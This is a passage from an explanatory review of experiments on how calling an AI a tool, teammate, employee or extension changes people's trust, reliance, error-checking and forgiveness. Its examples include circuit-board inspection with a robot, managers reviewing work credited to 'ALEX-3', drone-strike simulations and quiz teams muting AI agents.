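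The size of each effect is less certain than their sum. The researchers randomly assigned the labels, but not how much agency each student perceived. A student who is enthusiastic about AI will probably rate both its agency and its usefulness highly. This would make *b* too large, exaggerating both the benefit through agency and the direct harm but leaving their sum unchanged. The negative direct effects also did not appear consistently across the three studies. The sum matters more to a manager deciding what to call an AI, because the label has both effects.

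In the experiment with 505 students, the label "teammate" raised cognitive trust by 0.15 through perceived agency and affective trust by 0.13 through perceived conscious experience. These indirect effects describe how the label could raise trust, but they do not show that students who read "teammate" trusted the AI more overall.

Harris-Watson and colleagues recommend considering labels such as "support" or "assistant", which may suggest some agency without the risks of "teammate". This is plausible, but neither experiment compared "support" directly with "tool".

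### Trust after working with a language model

*Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate* (Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues, 2025) had 778 people work online with a commercial language model in real time, whereas participants in a vignette study never interact with the AI. The person and the model depended on each other in the task. The researchers presented the model to some participants as a tool and to others as a teammate.

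Flathmann and colleagues found that trust was significantly higher when they presented the model as a teammate, and that people expressed more positive sentiment when talking to it. But people's earlier experience with AI still predicted what they thought of their AI teammate.

This is the best evidence that a label can raise trust, because the sample was large and people judged a model they had used. The increase may not have been desirable, since the label did not make the model more reliable.

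An earlier paper from the same group points in the other direction. *The Purposeful Presentation of AI Teammates* (Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues, 2024; published online in 2023) studied what people thought of AI teammates before working with them. Calling the AI a tool instead of a teammate had small benefits for people's sense of job security and for adoption. Harris-Watson and colleagues cite the group's 2023 work as evidence that the word "teammate" can cause discomfort.

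The earlier paper also varied how much responsibility the AI had. People accepted an AI that shared a task equally with them, but they generally felt less secure in their jobs as its share grew. In a second study, it helped to present the AI's capabilities as endorsed by coworkers and by the person's own past experience. A recommendation from a colleague may therefore ease such worries more than a different label would.

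The two papers do not necessarily conflict, because trusting an AI to help with a task is different from feeling secure in a job. A drone operator could trust her AI teammate to find trucks and still worry that it will replace her. Timing may also matter, because people who have only read about an AI teammate have to imagine how it will behave, while people who have worked with a capable model can judge it by its answers. The experiments differed in too many ways to say which explanation is right.

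### When people disregard the label

People must notice a label before it can affect their trust by changing how they see the AI's role. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) asked participants to imagine a working day in recruiting or research with help from an AI. Some read about an AI in the role of a tool, and others about one in the role of a teammate. The relevant analysis covered about 150 people, most of them found through students' personal networks and an online survey platform.

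Afterwards, participants placed the AI on a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). The average was 27.67 for those who had read the tool version and 30.60 for the teammate version, and the difference was not significant (p = .416). Both groups saw the AI mostly as a tool, even though the teammate version changed the label and also described an AI that behaved proactively.

The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. After adjusting for gender and experience with AI, the estimated difference was 3.33 points with a standard error of 4.09, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 points in the opposite direction to 11 points in the expected one. Even an 11-point shift would have left the average participant on the tool side of the scale.

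Hoffmann and colleagues then looked at how participants themselves saw the AI, whichever version they had read. People who saw it more as a teammate reported more team cohesion, meaning a sense of belonging together and a wish to work towards shared goals. The correlation was .80, which is very high for psychological questionnaires.

The correlation between seeing the AI as a teammate and reporting more cohesion does not support the idea that calling it a teammate will bring a team closer together. People were randomly assigned a version to read, and the version had no detectable effect on how they saw the AI. Their perceptions came from something else, such as their existing beliefs about AI. Someone who likes working with AI may both see it as a teammate and report more cohesion, and would probably have done so under either label. Trust could also raise both ratings, as it correlated with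 each at about .6.

The two questionnaires also overlap. The one on teammate perception included the statement "The AI and I together form a social unit", and the one on cohesion included "I have a good relationship with the AI". People who agree with one statement are likely to agree with the other. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the two questionnaires may measure nearly the same thing. They also describe their hypotheses as exploratory, because they turned to role perception after finding that the versions themselves had little or no effect.

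Even so, the experiment is useful because it checked whether the framing changed how participants saw the AI. Without that check, a finding of no effect on trust could mean either that role perception does not matter or that nobody's perception changed. Participants could also see the AI as both a tool and a teammate. Those who rated it higher as a tool rated it only slightly lower as a teammate, with a correlation of −.21.

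*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar gap between how an AI is presented and how people see it. Participants played a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a pot that benefits the whole group. The researchers labelled one member of the group as either a human or an AI. Players found the AI trustworthy and considered it part of the team, but saw its role as more like a tool's than a teammate's. General trust was similar under both labels, and the group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, while the label did not.

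### From beliefs to answers

Chen and colleagues tested both beliefs and behaviour. In November 2024, they assigned 470 people to watch one of three videos about language models, or none. The videos were each about five minutes long and had the same introduction, conclusion and narrator. One presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text. Another presented them as tools and described suitable tasks, and the third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own.

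Participants then rated how far language models had 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired. On a seven-point scale, the average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in that video, so viewers were drawing their own conclusions. They attributed more thinking and emotion to the models but no more bodily sensation.

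The companion video made language models seem to have more of a mind, but it did not make people trust them more. People who had watched it rated their trust in the models' answers at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for the tool video. The result would fit the opposing effects that Harris-Watson and colleagues found, though Chen and colleagues did not test for them. A simpler explanation is that the tool video told people which tasks the models do well. A companion also differs from a team member, since people can have a companion without sharing any work.

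In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of the responses were correct, and half contradicted themselves, for example by stating that divers can visit a sunken city and then that diving there is banned. Contradictions were equally common in correct and incorrect responses.

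The videos made no significant difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

| Video | Answers that agreed with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

People were also poor at telling which answers to follow. Across all the groups, they agreed with about 80% of Theta's wrong answers (overreliance) and 71% of its right ones, which puts underreliance at about 29%. The difference between the two agreement rates was not statistically significant, and the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that few people could answer from memory. Still, there is no sign that a five-minute message about what a language model is brought either overreliance or underreliance close to zero.

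The machine video did affect how people treated contradictions. Participants who watched it agreed with 57% of the responses that contradicted themselves, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a language model as a machine may keep people more vigilant. That could be useful in everyday use, where a contradiction often means something is wrong. In this experiment, though, half of the contradictory responses were right, so rejecting more of them did not necessarily mean catching more errors.

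Using the model also weakened some of the videos' effects. Participants who had watched the companion video rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.83 if they had not yet answered the questions and 5.41 if they had. The corresponding ratings in the tool group were 5.33 and 4.79. If a few minutes with an unreliable model can shift beliefs this much, months of daily use may affect them far more than the label does.

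Other kinds of description may influence behaviour more. According to its title, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI for writing when it came with a description of its values. The finding does not show that calling an AI a "tool" or "teammate" would have the same effect, because those labels describe a role rather than values.

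### Why the experiments disagree

The studies differ in what participants did and what the researchers measured:

| Study | What people did | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris-Watson and colleagues | 505 students imagined a team | "Teammate" and "tool" | More perceived agency, with opposing effects on acceptance |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | About 150 people imagined a working day | AI described as a teammate or a tool | No detectable change in role perception |
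| Flathmann and colleagues, 2025 | 778 people worked with a language model | Model presented as a teammate or a tool | More trust in the teammate |
| Chen and colleagues | 604 people answered questions using prepared AI responses | Videos about machines, tools or companions | No significant change in overall reliance |

Vignettes let researchers change one word and keep everything else the same, but they may exaggerate that word's importance, because a reader who knows two sentences about an AI has little except the label to go on. Harris-Watson and colleagues accept that their experiments may show the upper limit of a label's effect. The live experiment by Flathmann and colleagues suggests that an effect on trust can persist through some real interaction, at least for the length of one online task.

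The vignette experiments also kept only careful readers. Harris-Watson and colleagues removed students who failed questions about the text or other attention checks, which reduced one sample from 876 to 485 and the other from 950 to 505. This makes sense in an experiment on wording, because people have to read a word to be influenced by it. But many employees will only skim their manager's announcement of an "AI teammate".

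The participants were mostly students and people recruited online, not pilots or drone crews. A trained operator has usually seen the system succeed and fail, and knows its particular faults. Lee and See's distinction between analytic and analogical trust suggests that the label should matter most to people who lack this experience and must judge the AI by its category. The label would then influence an operator most on her first day, before she has learned when the system fails.

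People may also report a change in trust without changing their behaviour. Chen and colleagues measured trust and reliance in separate experiments, so their results cannot show whether the people whose trust changed also relied on the model differently.

None of these experiments included the extension framing, and no published experiment appears to compare all three framings. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how AI relates to the self, counts 69 papers that treat AI as a tool outside the self, 88 that treat it as a collaborative partner and 24 that treat it as an extension. Even those 24 mostly concern an AI that represents or "clones" a person, rather than a device that becomes part of how someone perceives or moves.

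The effect of the label alone would also be harder to test for an extension. Researchers can call the same chatbot a tool or a teammate and change nothing else. They could tell people to think of it as part of their own mind, but incorporation is thought to depend on practice and rapid feedback, which a label doesn't provide. Such an experiment would test the idea of an extension but reveal little about the experience of having one.

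### What companies call their AI

Companies have adopted these labels much faster than researchers have tested them. RedMonk's *Will Your AI Teammate Bring Bagels to Standup?* (2026), a post by a software industry analyst, traces how the preferred word changed from "automation" to "assistant", then "copilot", and now "teammate" or "coworker". Asana, which makes work-management software, sells "AI Teammates" with job titles such as "Campaign Strategist" and "Bug Investigator". Google introduced a version of its Gemini coding software as an "AI coding teammate", and in January 2026 Anthropic launched a product called Cowork. Microsoft has described a stage at which AI agents join teams as "digital colleagues" and people become their bosses.

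RedMonk distinguishes a teammate, who shares your goals and wants you to succeed, from a coworker, who merely works in the same place. If that distinction holds, "coworker" should create lower expectations and be less likely to suggest loyalty, but none of the experiments above tested this.

These names are also meant to help sell AI by presenting it as an addition to the workforce rather than a replacement for it. It is doubtful that this reassures anyone, given how Harris-Watson's everyday acquaintances reacted. In 2024, the human-resources software company Lattice announced "digital workers" and reportedly cancelled the feature after a backlash. RedMonk suspects that the same announcement would have drawn little reaction by 2026. If so, the negative effect of "teammate" may shrink as people get used to the word, and experiments from a few years ago may overstate today's effect.

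Some companies choose what to call their AI products according to the audience. RedMonk found start-ups that called their products AI teammates or coworkers on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, but not on their own home pages. One of them, Promptless, used "AI Agents" on its home page instead, so customers may see the same software under two names.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* quotes the company's explanation that calling Claude "it" reflects "the new kind of entity that Claude is". Anthropic says the pronoun should not imply that Claude is a mere object, and that Claude may come to prefer another one. This differs from Shneiderman's view that any computing machine is just a tool.

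The document also differs from a product label because Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude and uses it in training. It may therefore affect users through the model's behavior, even if they never read it. An experiment that changes only what people are told would not measure this influence, because both groups would be talking to the same trained model.

Someone using Claude at work might open a product called Cowork, hear a manager call Claude a tool, and read in the news that its developer considers it a new kind of entity. The experiments gave each participant only one description and measured its effect soon after. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows which message prevails when people hear conflicting ones.

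## Do people check a team member less and forgive it less?

A label may change what people say about an AI without changing how they work. The practical questions are whether they check the AI's answers less carefully and how they react when it makes a mistake. There are three competing predictions about how people treat an AI they regard as a team member.

Social loafing is putting less effort into a task shared with a team than into the same task done alone. Psychologists have often found it in human teams, especially when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the members' work overlaps, or when a partner performs well. A drone operator whose AI crewmate has already searched a street might search it less carefully and miss whatever the AI missed.

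Another prediction is that people expect more of a colleague than of a device. Operators would then lose more trust in an AI team member after each mistake and start rejecting its correct answers.

The opposite prediction is that people forgive an AI teammate as they would a well-meaning colleague. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) give a reason in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*: trust in a tool depends on how well it works and falls quickly after a mistake, whereas trust in a humanlike partner also depends on whether it seems to mean well.

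Loafing happens before people notice a mistake, while high expectations and forgiveness affect how they respond to it, so an operator could loaf beside an AI teammate for an hour and then refuse to forgive its first obvious error.

### Looking without seeing

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people loaf when they work beside a robot. They had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students uncovered and how long they took.

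Some students worked alone. Others learned they were in a team with Panda, an industrial robot arm, and received images of boards on which Panda had apparently already marked the defects. Panda marked every defect in the first 240 images but missed five in the last 80.

Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects and missed about 15%, while students in the team found 3.30 and missed about 34%. Yet over the first three-quarters of the session, the two groups had uncovered similar areas and spent similar amounts of time, so a supervisor watching them would probably have noticed nothing wrong. The groups also rated their own effort and responsibility similarly afterwards. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the team members kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered.

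The evidence is fairly weak. The reported p-value of .029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .07. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people packed cotton balls into gift bags as fast and as accurately with a robot as alone, although they tended to report less effort with the robot.

It is also unclear whether being in a team caused the inattention, which resembles the complacency people show towards tools. Cymek and colleagues compare their result with an experiment on an ordinary automated aid, in which users opened the information that would have revealed the aid's error and still missed the error. They also cite a study in which experienced pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display without noticing that the mode was wrong.

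Panda's near-perfect record may have mattered more than its role. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a paper on pairs of human inspectors, cites earlier findings that people did not slack off when their partner was moderately reliable and sometimes worked harder when their partner was poor. If the same is true of machines, people will check an AI less as it improves, whether it is called a tool or a team member.

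### When the AI is an "employee"

The most direct test of a coworker label comes from office work. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their employer listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

In the experiment, 813 of these managers had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five job descriptions or budget documents. Managers in the same field received the same documents, but the researchers attributed them to an AI tool, an AI employee named ALEX-3 or a human employee named Alex.

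Wiles and colleagues measured the quality of the checking with an F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision (*P*) is the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors, and recall (*R*) is the share of the real errors that the manager flagged:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The score is low if either rate is low, so a manager can't do well by flagging everything or by flagging only one obvious error.

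Across all 813 managers, the description made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. It did make a difference among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts:

| Outcome among these managers | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them money | 50% | about 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | about 42% |
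| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | about 27% |

Managers who believed that the human Alex had written the documents showed no comparable drop in checking, so the managers were not simply treating ALEX-3 as they would a person. Wiles and colleagues describe an "accountability wedge", in which managers assign responsibility to a system that nobody can discipline. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that one manager's organisation had an AI agent named Kevin, and people there responded to errors by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

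Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the extra reviews amounted to "passing the buck". That may be too harsh, because the experiment paid managers for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised them for requesting one if they had caught more. A manager who knew she had checked badly was right to ask for help, though checking properly would have been better.

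People may loaf partly because they feel less responsible for the work. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes an experiment with 140 people in 32 brainstorming teams, in which diffusion of responsibility partly explained why people loafed in larger and more dispersed teams. The managers' results fit this explanation, but the students working with Panda felt as responsible as those working alone and still missed more defects.

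The main weakness of the managers' experiment is that the effect appears only in a subgroup. If 23% of the 813 managers came from organisations with AI on their charts, the subgroup had about 190 people, or some 60 for each description. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign managers to organisations, and companies that put AI on their charts tend to be larger and have managers who use AI more often. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or managers' use of AI could produce the same pattern, and found that none did. They argue that an "AI employee" means little until an employer gives it a formal place, which is plausible but needs another experiment to confirm.

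Publicity for the research has made the effect seem more general than it is. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,200 managers, who found 18% fewer errors when the AI was labelled an employee, but does not mention the subgroup. The label also seems to bring little benefit, as BCG Henderson Institute reports that it does not meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt AI.

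### What a voice and a face add

People can follow a machine's advice too readily even when nobody calls it an employee. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulation of drone warfare. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians.

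A robot gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong. Its answers were random, and it disagreed with participants half the time. Participants never learned which answers were correct.

In the first experiment, 135 people reversed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their initial answers were right in 72.1% of all trials, but their final answers were right in only 53.8% of the trials where the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, the reversal rate was 67.3% and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. In both experiments, people would have done better to ignore the robot.

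Making the robot more humanlike had little effect on these results. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of one. The second experiment compared three virtual robots:

| Virtual robot | Reversals when it disagreed |
|---|---|
| Humanlike body, face and gestures, with spoken reactions | 67.9% |
| Plain machine with the same spoken reactions | 68.9% |
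| Plain machine that gave its answers in a text box | 65.1% |

Spoken reactions therefore added about three or four percentage points, and a face and body added nothing more. Holbrook and colleagues argue that even a small increase matters when lives are at stake. But most of the overtrust already occurred with the text box. People were unsure of their own answers, and those who thought the robot was more intelligent changed their minds more often.

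These experiments do not show how people would treat the same machine if it were presented as a tool. The first introduced the robot to every participant as a partner, and even the text-box version in the second explained the task aloud beforehand. Without feedback, participants also had no clear mistake to forgive.

*Human or Machine?* (Bailey, 2025), a doctoral thesis, examined humanlike design and reliability together. Humanlike features could raise trust in an AI teammate, and emojis helped create a sense of connection and trust, but both effects depended on how reliable the AI was. Bailey warns that people may overtrust an unreliable AI with humanlike features.

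A humanlike manner can also reduce trust. In another of Bailey's experiments, an AI could gain trust by adapting its social behaviour to people's expectations, but a mismatch could cause mistrust and worse performance, and this harm was greater than the benefit of a match. A cheerful voice on the intercom might therefore make a drone operator trust the detector too much on a quiet day and irritate her during an attack.

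### Mistakes and second chances

The clearest evidence of forgiveness comes from earlier research, described by Holbrook and colleagues, in which a robot made an obvious mistake and then reacted with humanlike emotion in its face and voice. People considered it more trustworthy than a neutral version of the same robot that had made no mistake. The suggested explanation is that the reaction made the robot seem intelligent enough to notice its mistake.

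Such a reaction is useful information if a machine shows it only when it has detected a real error. But a designer could programme a detector to sound sorry without making it better at catching its mistakes, and an operator who then trusted it more would be worse off. The research measured how trustworthy the robot seemed, so it does not show whether people then checked it less.

A quiz tournament gives some evidence of what people do after an AI teammate's mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had 23 experienced quiz players compete alongside 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer it. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of that question and could lose them points. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game, a serious step that showed they no longer trusted it to answer alone.

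One AI heard the opening words of a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. But most teams were slower to give up. The preprint by Gor and colleagues compares each decision to mute with the best possible moment, judged with hindsight:

- 73% came too late, often after the AI had already cost the team points.
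- 18% came too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a game of twenty.
- 9% came at the best moment.

So the players were more often too patient than too harsh, but those who lost patience early gave up a lot of potential help. Eight of the nine teams still scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. The researchers presented every AI as a teammate, so we can't tell from the results whether players would have muted a "tool" sooner.

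### When one AI supports a wrong answer

In another part of the tournament, each team agreed on an answer and then saw its two AIs' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving a final answer. The teams' first answers were correct 42.8% of the time, compared with 81.7% for their final answers. Teams also became better at choosing between AIs that disagreed, picking the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later.

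Gor and colleagues report in their published abstract that teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer after getting the question wrong. This underreliance rose to 60.7% when an AI agreed with the team's wrong first answer. Teams gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.5% of cases.

The 60.7% refers to a very specific situation. The team's first answer is wrong, one AI gives the same wrong answer, and the other AI has the right one. In 60.7% of such cases, the team failed to adopt the right answer. The preprint by Gor and colleagues gives slightly different figures but shows how many cases they come from:

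| Situation after a wrong first answer, when at least one AI had the right one | Cases | Right answer not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 998 | 3.9% |
| Team was unsure or had no answer | 820 | 1.1% |
| Team was confident | 178 | 16.9% |
| One AI repeated the team's wrong answer | 31 | 64.5% |
| One AI repeated it and the team was confident | 21 | 81.0% |

The overall rate of rejecting correct help was low mostly because it included players who had little reason to defend their own answer. Confident players rejected correct help much more often, especially when an AI seemed to confirm what they already believed. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because there were only 31 cases.

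Gor and colleagues explain the result by confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already thinks. The team relied too little on the AI that was right but also agreed with the AI that was wrong, so "underreliance" describes only half of what happened. A drone operator with two detectors could make the same mistake by treating the one that agreed with her as an independent second opinion.

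Teams were also more likely to give up a correct first answer when neither AI agreed with it (12.9% of cases) than when at least one did (0.5%). The AIs in the tournament used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much weaker than today's best models. More accurate AIs would support wrong answers less often, but players might find it harder to reject the wrong answers they did support.

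### Arguments about method and arguments about roles

Matthews and colleagues propose that how people disagree with an AI depends on their mental model of it, meaning what they think it is and how they think it behaves. When they see it as an advanced tool, they question its method. They may think it uses the wrong procedure, or that it uses the right one but gives some of the evidence too much weight.

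Researchers can describe such a disagreement with the Brunswik lens model, which treats a judgement as a weighted sum of cues. Suppose the operator and the drone detector each rate how threatening a parked truck is:

threat = *w*₁ × location + *w*₂ × engine heat

The truck is in a suspicious location, which scores 1, but its engine is cold, which scores 0. The operator gives location a weight of 0.7 and heat 0.3, so her rating is 0.7. The detector uses the opposite weights and gets 0.3. Both use the same facts, so their ratings differ only because of the weights. Averaging the weights would give a rating of 0.5, but it would be better to check past cases to find out which cue predicts an ambush.

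When people see the AI as a humanlike teammate, they are more likely to interpret a disagreement in terms of motives and relationships. An operator may feel that the AI is belittling her work, taking over a job that is hers or trying to lead the crew. Averaging two numbers can't settle such a dispute. Matthews and colleagues expect it to require dialogue, an ability to see the other side's perspective, and trust in the partner's sincerity as well as its skill.

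In this theory, each view can also go wrong. Someone who sees a socially capable AI as a tool may never ask it to explain its intentions. Someone who thinks too highly of an AI teammate may accept whatever it says without arguing. So the theory predicts that the same disagreement can damage different kinds of trust, not that people always trust a teammate more or always forgive it less.

A simulation by Matthews's group offers some support. Participants judged threats in city scenes with a robot that usually disagreed with them. Some could question the robot, and some also heard its "inner speech", a spoken account of its reasoning. The researchers expected these features to make people trust the robot more and compromise with it. Instead, the features harmed the collaboration, compared with a single message explaining the robot's reasoning or a statement that it meant well.

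Matthews and colleagues suggest that conversation made the robot seem like an obstructive teammate, whereas participants could accept that a tool might be wrong about a difficult scene. They proposed this explanation after seeing the unexpected result, so the simulation is not an independent test of the theory. Inner speech has also helped in cooperative tasks with physical robots. Matthews and colleagues call the theory preliminary and say there is little evidence yet on how a humanlike mental model shapes conflict.

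### Separating the label from everything else

None of the experiments on checking and reversing answers changed only the label:

| Comparison | Label or role | Voice, face or body | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymek and colleagues: alone or in a team | Changed | The team saw a picture of the robot | Only the team saw the robot's marks |
| Holbrook and colleagues: physical or projected robot | Same | Changed | None intended |
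| Holbrook and colleagues: three virtual robots | Same | Changed | Two robots reacted to people's choices |
| Wiles and colleagues: AI tool or AI employee | Changed | Same, as both were only described in text | Name, time on the team and who produced the draft |

In the circuit-board experiment, the marks alone could explain the difference. A student who has seen a mark on every defect for an hour has good reason to expect one on the next defect, whether the marks come from a teammate or inspection software. To isolate the effect of the team role, the researchers would have needed another group that saw the same marks but was told they came from a "defect detector".

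The managers' experiment kept the documents the same but changed several parts of the description. In the tool version, managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool they had only recently started using. In the ALEX-3 version, they read that ALEX-3 had drafted them as a direct report who had been on the team for six months. A manager might check ALEX-3's work less because it seems experienced or seems to have worked independently. Time on the team is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the human Alex had also been there for six months.

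Researchers can also vary the rank of an AI's role. Matthews and colleagues cite an air traffic control simulation in which people were more likely to accept recommendations from an artificial agent if it was more humanlike and had a lower rank. "Teammate" may suggest an equal and "assistant" a subordinate, so the two labels could affect the same operator differently even if both make the AI seem equally human.

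Reliability is probably the most important thing to hold constant. Following a partner that has been right 19 times out of 20 is often sensible, and checking it less may free time for other work. It becomes overtrust only when the harm from following its errors outweighs the benefit of the time saved. So less checking alone doesn't show that a label did harm.

### An experiment that could decide

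To distinguish between loafing, high expectations and forgiveness, researchers could give every operator the same drone detector, which would give the same answers on the same clips. They would separately randomize whether the AI is called a "threat detector" or a "crew member", whether it answers in a silent box or by voice, and whether operators learn of an obvious mistake halfway through.

In the first half, the detector would be right almost every time but would miss a few threats. If operators loaf more with a "crew member", they would catch fewer of these misses. The researchers would have to count how many misses operators caught as well as how long they looked, because the students in the circuit-board experiment looked for long enough and still overlooked defects. They should also ask operators afterwards whether they saw the AI as a tool or a teammate, in case the label had not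 changed their view.

The second half would test forgiveness. Let *u* again be the rate of underreliance. The extra cost of a mistake by a crew member is then

*D* = (*u* with mistake − *u* without)<sub>crew member</sub> − (*u* with mistake − *u* without)<sub>tool</sub>

If the mistake raised underreliance from 10% to 25% for the crew member but from 10% to 18% for the tool, *D* would be 7 percentage points. A positive *D* supports the prediction that high expectations make people less forgiving of a crew member, and a negative one supports the prediction that people forgive a crew member more. The groups that never learn of a mistake are necessary because operators may also change how they work as they become tired or more practised.

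The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the label raised the rate at which people followed the AI's errors from 65% to 68%, roughly the increase from adding a voice in the drone simulation. Researchers would need about 3,900 independent decisions under each label for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The AI must make few errors, or operators would have no reason to relax. If each operator saw five errors, as in the circuit-board experiment, they would need at least 780 operators for each label.

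## Does treating AI as part of oneself weaken the check on its errors?

To check an AI's answer, a person has to treat it as separate from her own judgement, so that either could be wrong when the other is right. According to this argument, incorporation removes that separation. A drone operator who has come to feel the belt's signals as her own perceptions may not realise that there are two judgements to compare.

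Supporters of close coupling can reply that people notice faults in their own bodies faster than faults in equipment. A person feels a stone in her shoe without needing an alert. If an operator can predict a device's movements as precisely as those of her own arm, she should feel a wrong movement at once, while the user of a separate system would still be reading the output.

Two rates help to separate these claims. Let *c* be the share of the AI's errors that the operator examines, and *d* the share of those that she recognises as errors. If she follows every error that she misses, her overreliance is

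*o* = 1 − *cd*.

Treating AI as part of oneself may lower *c*, because people seldom examine what they take to be their own perception. But it could also raise *d*, or let people feel errors without examining anything.

The reply works only if the person already expects a particular result. When she reaches for a cup, she knows where her hand should go, so she can feel a robotic arm drift. When an AI decides which of a hundred clips shows a threat, she may have no expectation to compare its answer with. Errors in carrying out her intention should therefore be easier to feel than errors in the AI's judgement.

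Ayodele and colleagues think the boundary between a person and an AI loses its meaning once the two are closely coupled. They write that asking which of them had a thought is then as "philosophically arbitrary" as asking whether the hippocampus or the prefrontal cortex had it. But neurologists do ask which part of the brain is at fault when a patient's memory fails, and someone who finds a mistake in a report has a similar reason to ask where it came from. Ayodele and colleagues accept much of this in practice, since they hold that judging an AI's contribution usually requires knowing the subject well enough to work without it. They use the term "fluent incompetence" for students who produce good work with AI but cannot do it alone.

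### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

The best-known evidence on close coupling in office work comes from 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who used GPT-4 to advise a fictional company. They received business data and interview notes on its three brands, and had to recommend one for investment in a memo to the chief executive. From nearly 5,000 exchanges with the model, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, identified three styles of work:

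| Style | Share of consultants | How they worked | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | Used the AI at every stage, split the task into parts, challenged its answers and asked it to check them | How to work with AI |
| Centaur | 14% | Decided what to do and how, and used the AI for specific jobs | More about the subject |
| Self-automator | 27% | Gave the AI the data and instructions, then accepted its output with few or no changes | Neither |

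These are cyborgs in the cognitive sense, since they thought with the AI but wore no device. The centaurs are named after the half-human, half-horse creature, which has a visible join between its two parts. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives the example of a consultant who asked the model how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. Among the self-automators, 44% changed nothing in the AI's output.

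Centaurs recommended the correct brand most often. Their memos were about as persuasive as the cyborgs' and more persuasive than the self-automators'. According to Candelon and colleagues, the cyborgs kept their knowledge of the subject, but Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that they added little to it. A single task is weak evidence about skill because it shows what people practised more clearly than how much they retained.

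The centaurs' accuracy is consistent with the argument for a boundary, but the study does not show that working as a centaur made anyone more accurate, because the consultants chose how to work. A consultant who already understood brand strategy may have needed less help and also been more likely to choose the right brand. Walsh reports that the centaurs were partly trying to avoid relying too much on AI, and people that cautious might have been accurate however they worked. Candelon and colleagues go further than the evidence when they advise companies to encourage centaur behaviour where accuracy matters most.

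The self-automators are also a problem for the argument. They had not merged with the AI, since they knew it had done the work, but they still did not check the work. A clear boundary between person and AI makes checking possible, but people also need to be motivated to do it.

### Accuracy with and without AI

The 244 consultants appear to be the AI users from one half of a larger experiment with 758 consultants, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. In the other half, on a set of creative and analytical tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with AI worked faster and produced better answers than those without it. For the brand task, by contrast, the researchers made the spreadsheet seem complete but put details that changed the answer in the interview notes. GPT-4 tended to get this task wrong without guidance.

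In this experiment the researchers did assign people at random, though to AI access rather than to a style:

| Consultants | Correct brand | Coherence of the memo, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 5.9 |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 |
| With GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60.0% | 7.3 |

On average, access to the AI lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points. It also made the memos more coherent, including those that recommended the wrong brand, so a chief executive would have found the errors harder to spot.

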